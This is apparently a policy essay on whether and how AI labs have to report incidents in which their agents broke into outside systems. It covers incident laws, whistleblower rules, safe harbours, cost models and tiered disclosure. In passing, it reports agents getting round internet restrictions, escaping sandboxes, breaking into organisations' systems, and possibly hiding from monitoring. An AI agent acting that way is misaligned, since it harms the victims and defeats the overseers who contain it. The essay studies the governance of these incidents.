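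The Code probably covered GPT-5.6 Sol even with its classifiers off, because the model was already on sale. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it, so OpenAI would have struggled to use the research exclusion to avoid reporting the incident. A lab would have a stronger case for the exclusion if the only model involved were an unreleased prototype.

### Laws on ordinary breaches

Older laws on data breaches and cyber incidents mostly place the duty to report on the organisation that suffers the break-in. Under the EU's data protection law, an organisation that holds personal data must normally report a breach to its regulator within 72 hours of learning of it. American states require companies to warn people whose personal information an intruder has obtained. Neither rule would apply if an AI agent broke in but took no personal data.

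Companies listed on American stock exchanges must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is important to investors, but this rule applies to attacks on their own systems. It probably didn't require Google's parent company, which is listed, to announce that a Google model had broken into three other companies. Those companies might have had to report the break-ins themselves if they had known about them.

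Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, follows the same approach. It would extend cybersecurity duties to data centres and to companies that manage other organisations' IT. They would have to send a first notice of an incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. A lab that ran a large data centre might have to report an attack on the centre, but the bill wouldn't require it to report an attack by its own agent on someone else. A British committee's recommendations and Australia's planned law would address that gap.

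### What the European Commission has asked for

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to an earlier story about OpenAI notifying the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the AI Act. The notification is some evidence that OpenAI accepted it had a legal duty to report the attack, though companies also file reports as a precaution. On July 31, a Commission official said the AI Office would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally".

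Four weeks later, on August 29, the AI Office issued its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It asked developers of advanced models about safety, security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models already on the market. It also sent more than 30 companies a separate set of requests about copyright and training data.

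The Commission didn't name the companies that received the safety requests. On October 14, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's three break-ins. The AI Office had judged the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, describing requests about "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Her description closely matches the August requests, so these were probably the same ones.

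These requests have more force than the letters from House Democrats. The Commission can fine a company for a false, incomplete or misleading answer, and it can evaluate the model if the answers are inadequate. But requests for information come before formal proceedings, and they do not accuse either lab of breaking the law. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies at all. If a lab refused to answer because it thought its model was outside the Act, a court might have to settle the question. No answers, findings or fines have become public since the article appeared.

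### Protection for employees who speak up

A lab's employees may know about an incident that it hasn't reported. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who disclose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the disclosures with directors at least quarterly. If a dismissed employee shows that speaking up contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

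This protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The responder on call at OpenAI on June 27 might qualify, but a researcher who happened to see the agents' messages might not. Lawmakers dropped contractors from the bill, so the law wouldn't protect someone at an outside testing company such as Irregular. It protects disclosures to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to the victim or a journalist.

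California's general whistleblower law covers other employees who report suspected lawbreaking, and SB 53 leaves it in place. The general law may be more useful after a break-in, because an employee could report a suspected violation of hacking laws without considering whether 50 people might die.

New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, although employees there may have rights under other laws. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive applies to breaches of the AI Act. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter thought the existing protections had gaps and recommended a dedicated channel for AI disclosures. The AI Office opened one in November 2025.

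### What Congress might change

No American federal law specifically requires labs to report AI incidents. The most developed proposal in the House is the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced on July 23 with co-sponsors from both parties. It would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that vary by the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

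On September 17, the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and none of the other bills in its proposed package had reached the floor either. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the combined package could be ready for a floor vote in December. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends on January 3, 2027 lapses and has to be reintroduced.

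The FRONTIER Act would also replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. Illinois's law, SB 315, provides for audits, which could uncover unreported incidents if auditors may inspect a lab's internal records. A single federal reporting duty would spare labs from having to meet several deadlines. But if Congress adopted California's definition of an incident, the gaps in that definition would apply nationwide, and the states would have less power to close them.

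Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, has proposed a narrower bill devoted to reporting. According to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, developers would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents. The department would have to notify congressional leaders of the most serious cases within 48 hours. Developers would have to report a model's attempts to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, even if no one died.

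Moran's bill would probably cover the Hugging Face attack, because agents were getting round restrictions on their internet access. It is less certain to cover the Medicare breach, because the published list includes abilities that could help someone attack critical infrastructure but doesn't specifically include a break-in at an outside organisation. As in California, the bill focuses on what a model might do next, so a lab could have trouble fitting an actual but minor break-in into the categories.

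As of mid-September, Senate negotiators were still drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would also override state AI laws.

### What the labs have only promised

Most large labs publish a safety framework that sets out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what precautions they take. These frameworks began as voluntary commitments, but a California law, SB 53, has made them partly enforceable. It requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The framework must explain how the company identifies critical safety incidents and manages the risk that a model used internally will evade oversight.

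A lab could therefore break the law by ignoring its own rules for handling an incident, even if SB 53 didn't require it to report the incident. Those rules might be a better basis for a case about the warnings in June than the reporting duty. But that depends on how precisely the lab wrote them, since a promise to "respond appropriately" is hard to break.

The lab can also change its own rules without the state's permission. Under SB 53, it has 30 days to publish and justify a material change. In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic could do this by rewriting its own document, even though the promise was arguably the most demanding any lab had made.

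Independent evaluators working inside labs would give outsiders a closer view. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that labs allow this in his September 12 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic committed to doing so, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

An evaluator who was at OpenAI every day might have noticed the message board in May. But the pledge will be much more useful if evaluators can search records themselves, publish without the lab's approval and stay on after an embarrassing finding. The pledge gives them no legal right to any of this, so a lab could ask them to leave and face only bad publicity.

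President Trump signed the White House accord of September 29 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, its commitments cover internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. NDTV Profit reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it isn't legally binding.

| Promise | Who can check it? | What happens if a lab breaks it? |
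|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | California's attorney general, and New York's from 2027; the AI Office for models under the EU Act | Fines under state law; possible action in the EU |
| Embedded evaluators | The evaluators, as far as the lab gives them access | No specific penalty |
| White House accord | The lab's external auditor and board; an overseer whom Trump said he would appoint | No specific penalty |

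An auditor under the accord could find problems that the company had missed, but companies generally choose and pay their own auditors. It also matters whether the auditor could publish its findings or had to give them only to the board. On October 4, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo. It is unclear whether he will oversee the accord. If he does, he will still need separate legal authority to demand a lab's records.

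A company can face legal consequences if it misleads people about its voluntary promises. The FTC and state attorneys general can act against deceptive business practices, as California is doing in its lawsuit against OpenAI. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. These rules work better against false assurances than against silence, so a lab that said nothing about a break-in might be legally safer than one that published a careless account.

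Anthropic and OpenAI could make their recent promises more credible without waiting for Congress. SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The two companies could use that section to commit to giving evaluators access, including the right to search records and publish findings. California could then penalise either company for breaking the commitment, and a company that later removed the commitment would have to explain why publicly.

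## Does the threat of punishment make labs disclose less?

A lab that publishes a candid account of a break-in gives evidence to anyone who might sue or prosecute it. Senator Hawley based his inquiry on OpenAI's technical report, and California's complaint relies on a count of incidents that OpenAI gave investigators. A cautious lawyer at another lab might conclude that it is safer to find and disclose less. But if labs faced no penalties at all, they could stay silent without consequence.

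Governments have two main ways to ease this conflict. A no-blame investigation looks for causes and lessons without deciding who is legally liable, and a safe harbour waives some or all penalties for those who report promptly.

### How liability affects what a company finds and says

The threat of punishment can affect disclosure long before a lab drafts a public statement. A lab that expects lawsuits has a reason to search its old logs less thoroughly, because anything it finds may become evidence. OpenAI said its log review was costing more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age, and a finance director might object to spending that much to uncover the company's own liabilities. Staff may also put less in writing. Managers may route the inquiry through lawyers to keep it confidential, and the lawyers may want to delay notifying the victim until they have all the facts.

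There is good evidence from cybersecurity that lawyers can limit what investigators write down. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than 60 people who deal with data breaches, including lawyers, forensic investigators and insurers. Lawyers in charge of breach investigations often told the forensic firm to leave out its recommendations or write no final report, in case a plaintiff obtained it. The company's own security staff could then miss the lessons. Interviews can't establish how common this is, and lawyers don't always prevent disclosure. OpenAI published 37 pages even though it had hired CrowdStrike to assist its lawyers.

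Without penalties, a different problem arises because labs that disclose incidents look worse than labs that don't. OpenAI's count of more than 80 incidents makes it look careless next to Google, which has published no count and has faced no known penalty for keeping quiet about three break-ins. A lab that searched hard for incidents and published everything it found could lose customers to a rival that did neither.

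### What happened in aviation

In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but not other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA flight hit the same mountain on the same approach, killing all 92 people on board.

America's aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), set up a programme for reporting such near misses in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power over them, took over the programme in 1976. Under the resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System, a pilot who breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days normally escapes a fine or suspension, though the FAA can still record the violation. The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or pilots with another violation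 in the previous five years. NASA removes names before sharing the reports.

NASA has received more than two million reports, so pilots evidently trust the system. But it is unclear from the total how many pilots would have reported without the immunity.

Denmark comes closer to a before-and-after test. In 2001, it made it an offence for air traffic controllers not to report incidents, and protected those who reported within 72 hours. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), from the Global Aviation Information Network, says the Danish air traffic control company received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. Reports of aircraft flying too close together rose only from 15 to between 40 and 50, so most of the increase came from events that controllers had seldom reported before. Denmark introduced the protection and the duty together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

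These results apply better to a lab's employees than to the lab itself. Pilots usually know right away when they have made a mistake, and NASA can keep a pilot anonymous because there are hundreds of thousands of them. Readers could tell which lab wrote a report about 1,200 agents even if its name were removed. A confidential channel could still help an engineer who notices a problem and fears being blamed for it.

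The American ban on using accident board reports in damages suits also gives only limited support for protecting labs. It has existed in some form since 1938, so researchers can't compare it with a recent period without one. The ban doesn't stop bereaved families from suing airlines, and a similar rule for AI wouldn't protect anything a lab had published itself.

### What happened when companies reported on themselves

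The FAA runs a separate programme for airlines, which are closer to labs in size and legal resources. An airline can avoid a fine if it reports an unintentional violation before the FAA learns of it, stops the violation and fixes the cause. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines reported that it had missed inspections for cracks on 46 planes. An FAA supervisor knew that it kept flying them for about another week. Southwest paid $7.5 million after FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress. The same could happen with AI, because a regulator that deals with only a few labs may become too friendly with them.

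Environmental regulation offers more systematic evidence. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. Short and Toffel (2008) found in *Coerced Confessions* that facilities were more likely to report themselves if they had immunity for what they reported, and also if a regulator had recently taken enforcement action against them. The study therefore supports both leniency and the threat of punishment. Its findings may not apply to AI labs, though, because in most places nobody inspects them as environmental regulators inspect factories.

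American states adopted data breach notification laws in different years. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used this variation to compare identity theft reports across states from 2002 to 2009, and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1%. The benefit is modest, but it is some evidence that notification helps victims, which probably applies to AI break-ins too. The study doesn't measure how many companies obeyed the laws, and a similar study of labs would be almost impossible because there are so few labs and most are in one state.

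*Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) examined concealment more directly. When a listed company disclosed an attack on its own systems, its shares fell by about 0.7%. When the company had withheld the attack and someone else revealed it, they fell by about 3.6% in the month of discovery. Managers seem to have withheld the more serious attacks, so the difference isn't purely a punishment for hiding them. The study also estimated that managers disclosed an attack when investors already thought there was about a 40% chance of one. If labs behave similarly, they will disclose incidents voluntarily mainly when outsiders are already suspicious.

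### The lawsuit against OpenAI

On September 29, 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had indicated it wouldn't sue, and that LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, thought it important that "somebody do it".

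LASST argues that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems without permission, or causing its agents to do so. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that LASST also relies on a section of the state's civil code, in force since January, that prevents an AI developer from arguing in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". But LASST still has to show that OpenAI acted knowingly, and the agents' autonomy doesn't settle what OpenAI's staff knew.

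OpenAI's openness made the company easier to sue. An important claim in the lawsuit is that OpenAI had early warnings, which Law360 reports in its headline, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. Most of the public evidence about what OpenAI's staff had noticed in May and June comes from OpenAI's own report. The complaint also alleges that roughly 700 agents took part in the hack, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. That figure first appeared in the investigation OpenAI had commissioned.

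A legal test based on what a company knew can also reward it for not looking for problems. Strict liability, under which a company pays for harm whatever it knew and however careful it was, would remove that advantage. According to Liu, the law professor Paul Ohm urged senators to consider strict liability when AI agents cause death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure. But reporting an incident would still expose a company to legal claims, and Ohm's proposal wouldn't cover most of the 2026 break-ins.

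LASST's lawsuit may fail before the court considers the question of knowledge, because LASST was not a victim. It is suing under California's unfair competition law and says the incident forced it to divert resources to educating regulators and the public. The state's supreme court accepted a similar argument in 2023, in the California Medical Association's suit against the insurer Aetna, so the claim isn't hopeless. In the statement that reporters quoted, OpenAI called the incident serious but the lawsuit "completely without merit", and didn't explain why.

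LASST wants a court order rather than money. The order would bar OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission and require changes to how the company develops AI. A company that breaks a court order can be held in contempt, so each time OpenAI reported a later break-in, it could be supplying evidence of contempt. I think a judge who granted the order should make clear that prompt reporting would count in OpenAI's favour.

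Whitmer also said the legal theory would apply to other companies' incidents, which might worry Anthropic, since it volunteered its own. Anthropic still disclosed more activity by its agents on October 9, ten days after LASST sued. It didn't name the websites, though that may have been to protect their owners rather than itself. There is no clear sign so far that the lawsuit has made labs disclose less, but outsiders couldn't easily tell if a lab decided not to search or publish.

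### Leniency in Australia

Albanese said in September that the government's inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to WSVN's *OpenAI’s breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*. But the police did not open an investigation, and by November Head Topics reported that OpenAI was not expected to face consequences.

In practice, OpenAI got something like a safe harbour, but one that gives the next lab little reason to report quickly. OpenAI was treated leniently even though it had waited at least 29 days to report the breach. Nobody had promised leniency beforehand, so the prospect of it couldn't have encouraged OpenAI to come forward in August.

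The law could do this more deliberately. Piper Alderman reports that Australia's parliamentary committee on AI wants to expand the country's "limited use" protections, which restrict how regulators can use information that a company has volunteered. The government's rapid review made a similar recommendation. These protections are not a full safe harbour, because a regulator may still be able to punish the company using evidence from elsewhere. The committee's version would protect voluntary disclosures, but the government plans to make reporting compulsory. Unless the new law deals with this, the reports that labs have to file might not be protected.

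The government's announcement doesn't mention limited use, but it includes penalties for labs that fail to notify it "rapidly", according to Information Age. Australia could therefore protect labs that report promptly and punish those that don't, as Denmark did for its controllers. The British trade committee also wants both compulsory reporting of near misses and clearer liability, according to the Society for Computers & Law. Parliament would have to decide how to combine the two.

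Uber's 2016 data breach set a precedent for punishing concealment separately from the incident itself. Hackers took data on 57 million users and drivers, and the company paid them $100,000 and kept quiet for a year. Uber later paid American states $148 million, and a jury convicted its former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing an FTC investigation and concealing a felony. The case against Sullivan depended partly on the FTC already investigating Uber, so his silence might not have been a crime without that investigation. The FTC is now investigating several AI labs, which makes hiding evidence riskier for them too.

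### Comparing three designs

A simple calculation helps to show when a lab would report. Suppose a lab discovers that its agent has broken into a company that hasn't noticed. All the amounts here are invented:

- Any incident that becomes public costs the lab $10 million in staff time and lost business.
- Fines and damages for the break-in come to $50 million.
- A lab that gets caught hiding a break-in loses another $20 million of business because people trust it less.
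- A heavy penalty for concealment, where the law has one, is $120 million.

The safe harbour waives the $50 million penalty if the lab reports promptly. The expected cost of hiding an incident is what the lab would pay if somebody else found it, multiplied by the chance of that happening.

| Design (costs in $ million) | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of hiding: 10% chance of discovery | 50% chance | 90% chance | Reporting is cheaper if the chance is above |
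|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties only | 60 | 8 | 40 | 72 | 75% |
| Safe harbour for prompt reports | 10 | 8 | 40 | 72 | 12.5% |
| Safe harbour and heavy penalty for concealment | 10 | 20 | 100 | 180 | 5% |

The last column is the cost of reporting divided by the cost of getting caught. With penalties only, for example, it is 60 divided by 80, or 75%. Adding the heavy concealment penalty without a safe harbour would reduce this to 30%, which means that much of the benefit comes from punishing concealment.

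The safe harbour's threshold depends heavily on the size of that penalty. With a penalty of $1 million, the most California can fine a lab for one violation of SB 53, the threshold would fall only from 12.5% to 12.3%. With a penalty of $300 million, the European maximum for a company with turnover of $10 billion, it would fall to 2.6%.

The result also depends on what the safe harbour covers. If the lab still had to pay the victim $20 million in damages, reporting would cost $30 million. The threshold would rise to 37.5% with the safe harbour alone and 15% with the heavy penalty. Governments may have good reasons to make labs compensate victims, but they would then need a larger penalty for concealment to get the same incidents reported.

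The most important number is the chance that an incident will be discovered, and nobody knows it. Published cases are a misleading guide because they leave out the incidents nobody found. The chance was high for the attack on Hugging Face and probably low for the Medicare breach. Outsiders do sometimes find quieter activity. Transluce found attempted break-ins from May that OpenAI hadn't disclosed, at a University of New Mexico digital library and the website Data USA, according to Common Dreams' *Australian Officials Investigating OpenAI's Hacking of Country's Universal Healthcare System Portal* (2026).

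Governments can raise the chance of discovering a concealed incident by protecting whistleblowers and giving auditors access to logs. With a safe harbour and a 3% chance of discovery, the concealment penalty would have to exceed $253 million before reporting an incident became cheaper than concealing it, but with a 6% chance, $87 million would be enough.

People who want labs punished might object that a safe harbour lets them off. Thinkable Review argues that AI executives should "risk ruin" if they don't invest in preventing such incidents, and reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent refused to let OpenAI blame "a bunch of agents". The objection is right about incidents that will probably come out anyway. At a 90% chance of discovery, a lab facing only penalties would report and pay $60 million, and a safe harbour would cut that to $10 million. But at a 10% chance, a lab facing only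 penalties would hide the incident, at an expected cost of $8 million. With a safe harbour and a heavy penalty for concealment, it would report and pay $10 million, so it would have slightly more reason to prevent break-ins than under penalties alone.

A sensible safe harbour would therefore exclude incidents that a victim, reporter or regulator had already found. The American environmental policy has a similar condition. OpenAI wouldn't have qualified for protection over the Hugging Face attack, because the victim announced it first, but it could have qualified over the Medicare breach if it had reported it in time.

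The calculation assumes that the lab already knows about the break-in, but a lab can avoid knowing by not searching. Suppose there is a 50% chance that its old logs contain a break-in and a 10% chance that outsiders would find it. The heavy concealment penalty gives the lab no reason to search, because it applies only to incidents the lab knows about. A lab that never searches therefore risks only the $60 million for the break-in itself, an expected cost of $3 million. A lab that searches and reports what it finds under the safe harbour expects to pay $5 million, plus the cost of the search.

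Anthropic and OpenAI searched anyway, so they evidently cared about something the calculation leaves out, such as fixing a flaw before it causes a worse incident. But both began their wide searches after Hugging Face had gone public, when outsiders were paying much more attention.

The aviation system partly addresses this, because a pilot's ten days to report a mistake can start when the pilot should have known about it. If the law treated a missed break-in as concealed whenever a reasonable search would have found it, not searching would cost the lab an expected $9 million instead of $3 million. It would then be worth spending up to $4 million on a search, which would pay for about eight days of OpenAI's log review.

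## How much do labs owe affected organisations, regulators and the public?

Penalties and safe harbours influence what a lab will disclose, but they don't determine what it ought to disclose. A lab may owe a victim prompt notice even where no law requires it, and some legally required reports may help nobody.

What a lab owes depends on the audience and the information. Affected organisations, regulators, independent researchers and the public all have some claim to hear from the lab. They might want to know that an incident occurred, how it worked technically, what caused it (including managers' decisions), or how often such incidents happen. If an agent steals a hospital's password, for example, the hospital needs to know which one within hours. It can wait to learn who approved the test, though that might matter a great deal to a voter who has no use for the password.

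### Where would a duty come from?

The simplest reason labs owe anyone an account of an incident is that they expose other people to a risk those people haven't agreed to. For much the same reason, a driver who dents a parked car owes the owner a note explaining what happened and how to get in touch, but doesn't have to tell the public. This reason strongly supports telling an affected organisation promptly, with enough technical detail to repair the damage, but gives much less support to publishing those details.

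It does support publishing the rate of incidents. The agents of 2026 could have picked many other targets, so anyone who ran a website bore a little of the risk. Website owners can't judge that risk unless labs disclose how often their agents escape.

Unequal knowledge is a weaker ground by itself, because companies have no duty to disclose most of what they know and outsiders don't. It becomes a reason to disclose when people need the knowledge to protect themselves, as Anthropic's victims did when they had noticed nothing. It also matters when a lab has given public assurances that outsiders can't check, although a regulator with access to the lab's records could check them on everyone's behalf. Unequal knowledge is therefore a reason for labs to give a regulator a full account, and to publicly correct any earlier assurance that turns out to be false.

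Other labs and testing companies also need to learn how a sandbox failed, but they rarely need the victim's name. This is a reason to share technical details and causes with people who can use them, after removing whatever identifies the victim. There is a stronger case for publishing them when it is hard to predict who those people are. OpenAI's public statement prompted Anthropic's search, but a confidential report would have done so only if a regulator had passed it on.

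Outsiders who know what to look for may also find problems that a lab has missed. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The study covered commercial services, so the figure may not apply to break-ins by agents under test.

Democratic control is the only argument that clearly supports telling the public about management decisions. AI agents may affect nearly everyone, and voters can't sensibly choose between strict and lax rules if they don't know whether labs stop a test after a warning. OpenAI's Jason Kwon accepted something like this in Sydney. Pearlman quotes him as wanting "lawmakers, policymakers and democratic societies" to have a say in how the technology develops.

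It is fair to leave the technical details to a regulator, because democracies delegate this kind of work. Citizens elect politicians who appoint people to read nuclear inspectors' files, for example. But the public then has to judge the regulator, which is difficult if the official findings are also kept secret, as they were in Australia. Democratic control therefore supports publishing the causes, the main decisions and the rate, but it doesn't require a lab to publish its log files.

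### What the Transparency Index measures

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which university researchers have published since 2023, scores how much AI companies disclose. Foundation models are large, general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. For the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies and scored 13 of them, giving each company one point for every indicator it satisfied out of 100. The indicators range from training data to whistleblower policies.

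Seven companies prepared reports on themselves, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public documents. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then correct or add to their disclosures, and these changes raised the average score by almost 10 points.

| Company | Total score (out of 100) | Monitoring after release (out of 7) |
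|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 7 |
| Writer | 72 | 6 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 5 |
| Anthropic | 46 | 4 |
| Google | 41 | 3 |
| Amazon | 39 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 0 |
| Meta | 31 | 2 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 0 |
| Mistral | 18 | 3 |
| Midjourney | 14 | 0 |
| xAI | 14 | 0 |

According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. The comparison is rough because 55 of the indicators were new, others were stricter, and the list of companies had changed. But some companies did withhold information they had disclosed a year earlier. OpenAI, for example, no longer named its provider of computing power. The share of contacted companies that agreed to prepare a report also fell, from 74% to 30%. Anthropic didn't prepare one in 2025, which may have lowered its score, since a company that writes its own report can include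 information that nobody else could find.

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that openness depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business. But IBM sells mostly to other businesses, which often want to know how a supplier built its model, and it isn't competing to build the most capable model. OpenAI might lose more by being equally open.

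The Index is a poor guide to whether a lab will disclose a break-in. Only two of its 100 indicators concern incidents. They cover whether a company discloses major security incidents and misuse incidents involving its model, and both are among the seven indicators on monitoring after release. OpenAI got five of those seven points, a score a company could get without disclosing any incidents.

The one-line definitions of these two indicators don't mention how quickly a company told the victim, what its managers decided or how many incidents it left out. The Index also scored only each company's flagship model, which for OpenAI was o3, so it would not have covered a research prototype like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

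Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that documented reports of AI incidents are increasing, but it also doesn't measure how often incidents happen. The increase could reflect more incidents, more use of AI or more people looking. To give a useful rate, a lab would have to publish its number of agent runs as well as its number of incidents. If one lab reports 10 incidents in a million runs and another reports four in 100,000, the second has reported fewer incidents but has four times the rate.

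Labs would also need to count incidents in the same way. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open question whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. The Hugging Face attack could count as one incident or as about 700, depending on whether a lab counts attacks or agents.

### Good and bad reasons to withhold

Wan and colleagues also recorded why companies withheld information. For 27 indicators, Anthropic's entry was the same sentence about protecting competitive advantages and intellectual property. Google was more specific about computing power, saying that competitors or attackers could combine the figures with other details to work out how it builds its models.

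Google's explanation is sensible for computing power, but it wouldn't justify hiding a break-in. Disclosing that a model entered three companies' systems reveals almost nothing about how Google built the model. Trade secrets can justify redacting parts of a public report and giving some training details only to a regulator, which must keep them confidential. They don't justify silence, and they rarely justify delay, because a lab can usually leave the secret out and publish the rest. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents that involve AI agents, warns that companies may under-report if they fear exposing intellectual property.

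An unpatched flaw is a good reason to delay publishing technical details, but not to delay telling the organisation that has to fix it. Security researchers already have a workable compromise. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the software's maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. In 2025 it also began announcing which product had a flaw, without describing the flaw, within about a week of telling the maker. A lab could likewise announce a break-in while keeping the agent's route secret for a fixed period.

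Some information would help attackers long after a patch. If agents had discovered a general way to hide from monitoring, for instance, a lab might reasonably keep the method from the public for years and share it only with people who could defend against it. But a broad description is often harmless. Eight of the 13 companies in the Index disclose how they protect their models from theft, including Anthropic and Google, even though both cite security as a reason to withhold other information.

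Labs should redact personal data from what they publish. A lab can announce that an agent opened 2,000 patients' records without naming the patients. The affected organisation needs the names, because it has to warn the patients. Deciding what to give researchers is harder, since they may need to read full transcripts. Sidhu and colleagues note that attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information from anonymised data. A lab should therefore let researchers read transcripts on a secure computer instead of posting them online.

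Early findings often turn out to be wrong, which is a reason to delay explanations but not the first notice. Microsoft published a mistaken theory about its stolen key in 2023, but its more serious failure was leaving the theory uncorrected for six months. Sidhu and colleagues describe the simple precaution of marking each date in a report as known, estimated or unknown. Labs could do the same for other facts, such as the number of records an agent read.

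Public alarm is the weakest reason for keeping quiet, because when accurate information would alarm people, they often have good reason to be alarmed. Silence about the Medicare breach also didn't stop Australians from worrying about AI. Pearlman cites a survey from August 2026, a month before the government announced the breach, in which 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and only 17% as an opportunity. People can still overreact, and a headline about a hacked health system sounds much worse than the facts of the Medicare case. A lab can reduce this danger by explaining what its agent didn't reach, and it might wait a few hours while the victim sets up a helpline.

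### Proposals for tiered disclosure

Most good reasons for withholding information apply only to some audiences, so tiered disclosure gives each audience a different amount of detail. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose a system that divides information by subject.

Governments alone would learn how a lab builds and trains its models. Governments, other labs and independent experts would all receive three further kinds of information:

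- results of safety evaluations
- reports of incidents and near misses
- descriptions of safeguards, including cases in which they failed or the lab hadn't adopted them

Labs would have a reason to join because they would get other labs' information only if they contributed their own. Copies for labs and experts could omit the reporting company's name, but trusted government bodies would know it. Kolt and colleagues also require a government recipient to have good information security. This is sensible, because a regulator that collected reports of unpatched flaws would attract hackers.

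Kolt did this work at Google DeepMind. The paper isn't company policy, and Google's handling of its three break-ins fell well short of what it proposes. The paper's list of reportable incidents includes a system being used to get into an unauthorised network, so under its scheme Google would have told governments, other participating labs and independent experts.

The scheme has two weaknesses for incidents like those of 2026. First, its lists of recipients include neither the affected organisation nor the general public. It was meant to inform developers and policymakers, so someone who applied it strictly could tell a rival lab about a break-in before telling the victim.

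The second is that the line between the tiers is blurred, as Kolt and colleagues acknowledge. They put training objectives, such as the rewards a model receives, in the tier for governments only. But OpenAI found that training had rewarded its prototype for some of the behaviour that later caused harm. On a strict reading, other labs would not have received that finding, although they could have used it to check their own training for the same fault.

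*Beyond Predictable Paths* instead proposes varying the detail according to how a report will be used, so there could be different versions for the public, for reproducing the incident and for a court case. To protect privacy, standard reports would generally use categories rather than narrative, with each category broad enough to cover many incidents. This would work well for thousands of similar reports, but with only a few labs, the categories would have to be so broad that readers learned little. For example, "unauthorised access caused by poor containment" would describe most of the hacking-test incidents of 2026 without showing that a manager had ignored a warning.

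Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan's *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) gives more weight to the risk that private analysis may never lead to public accountability. It suggests releasing part of the data to the public or sending oversight bodies regular reports on trends. Either would fill some of the gap that Kolt and colleagues leave, but if the lab chose what to release, it could leave out embarrassing decisions.

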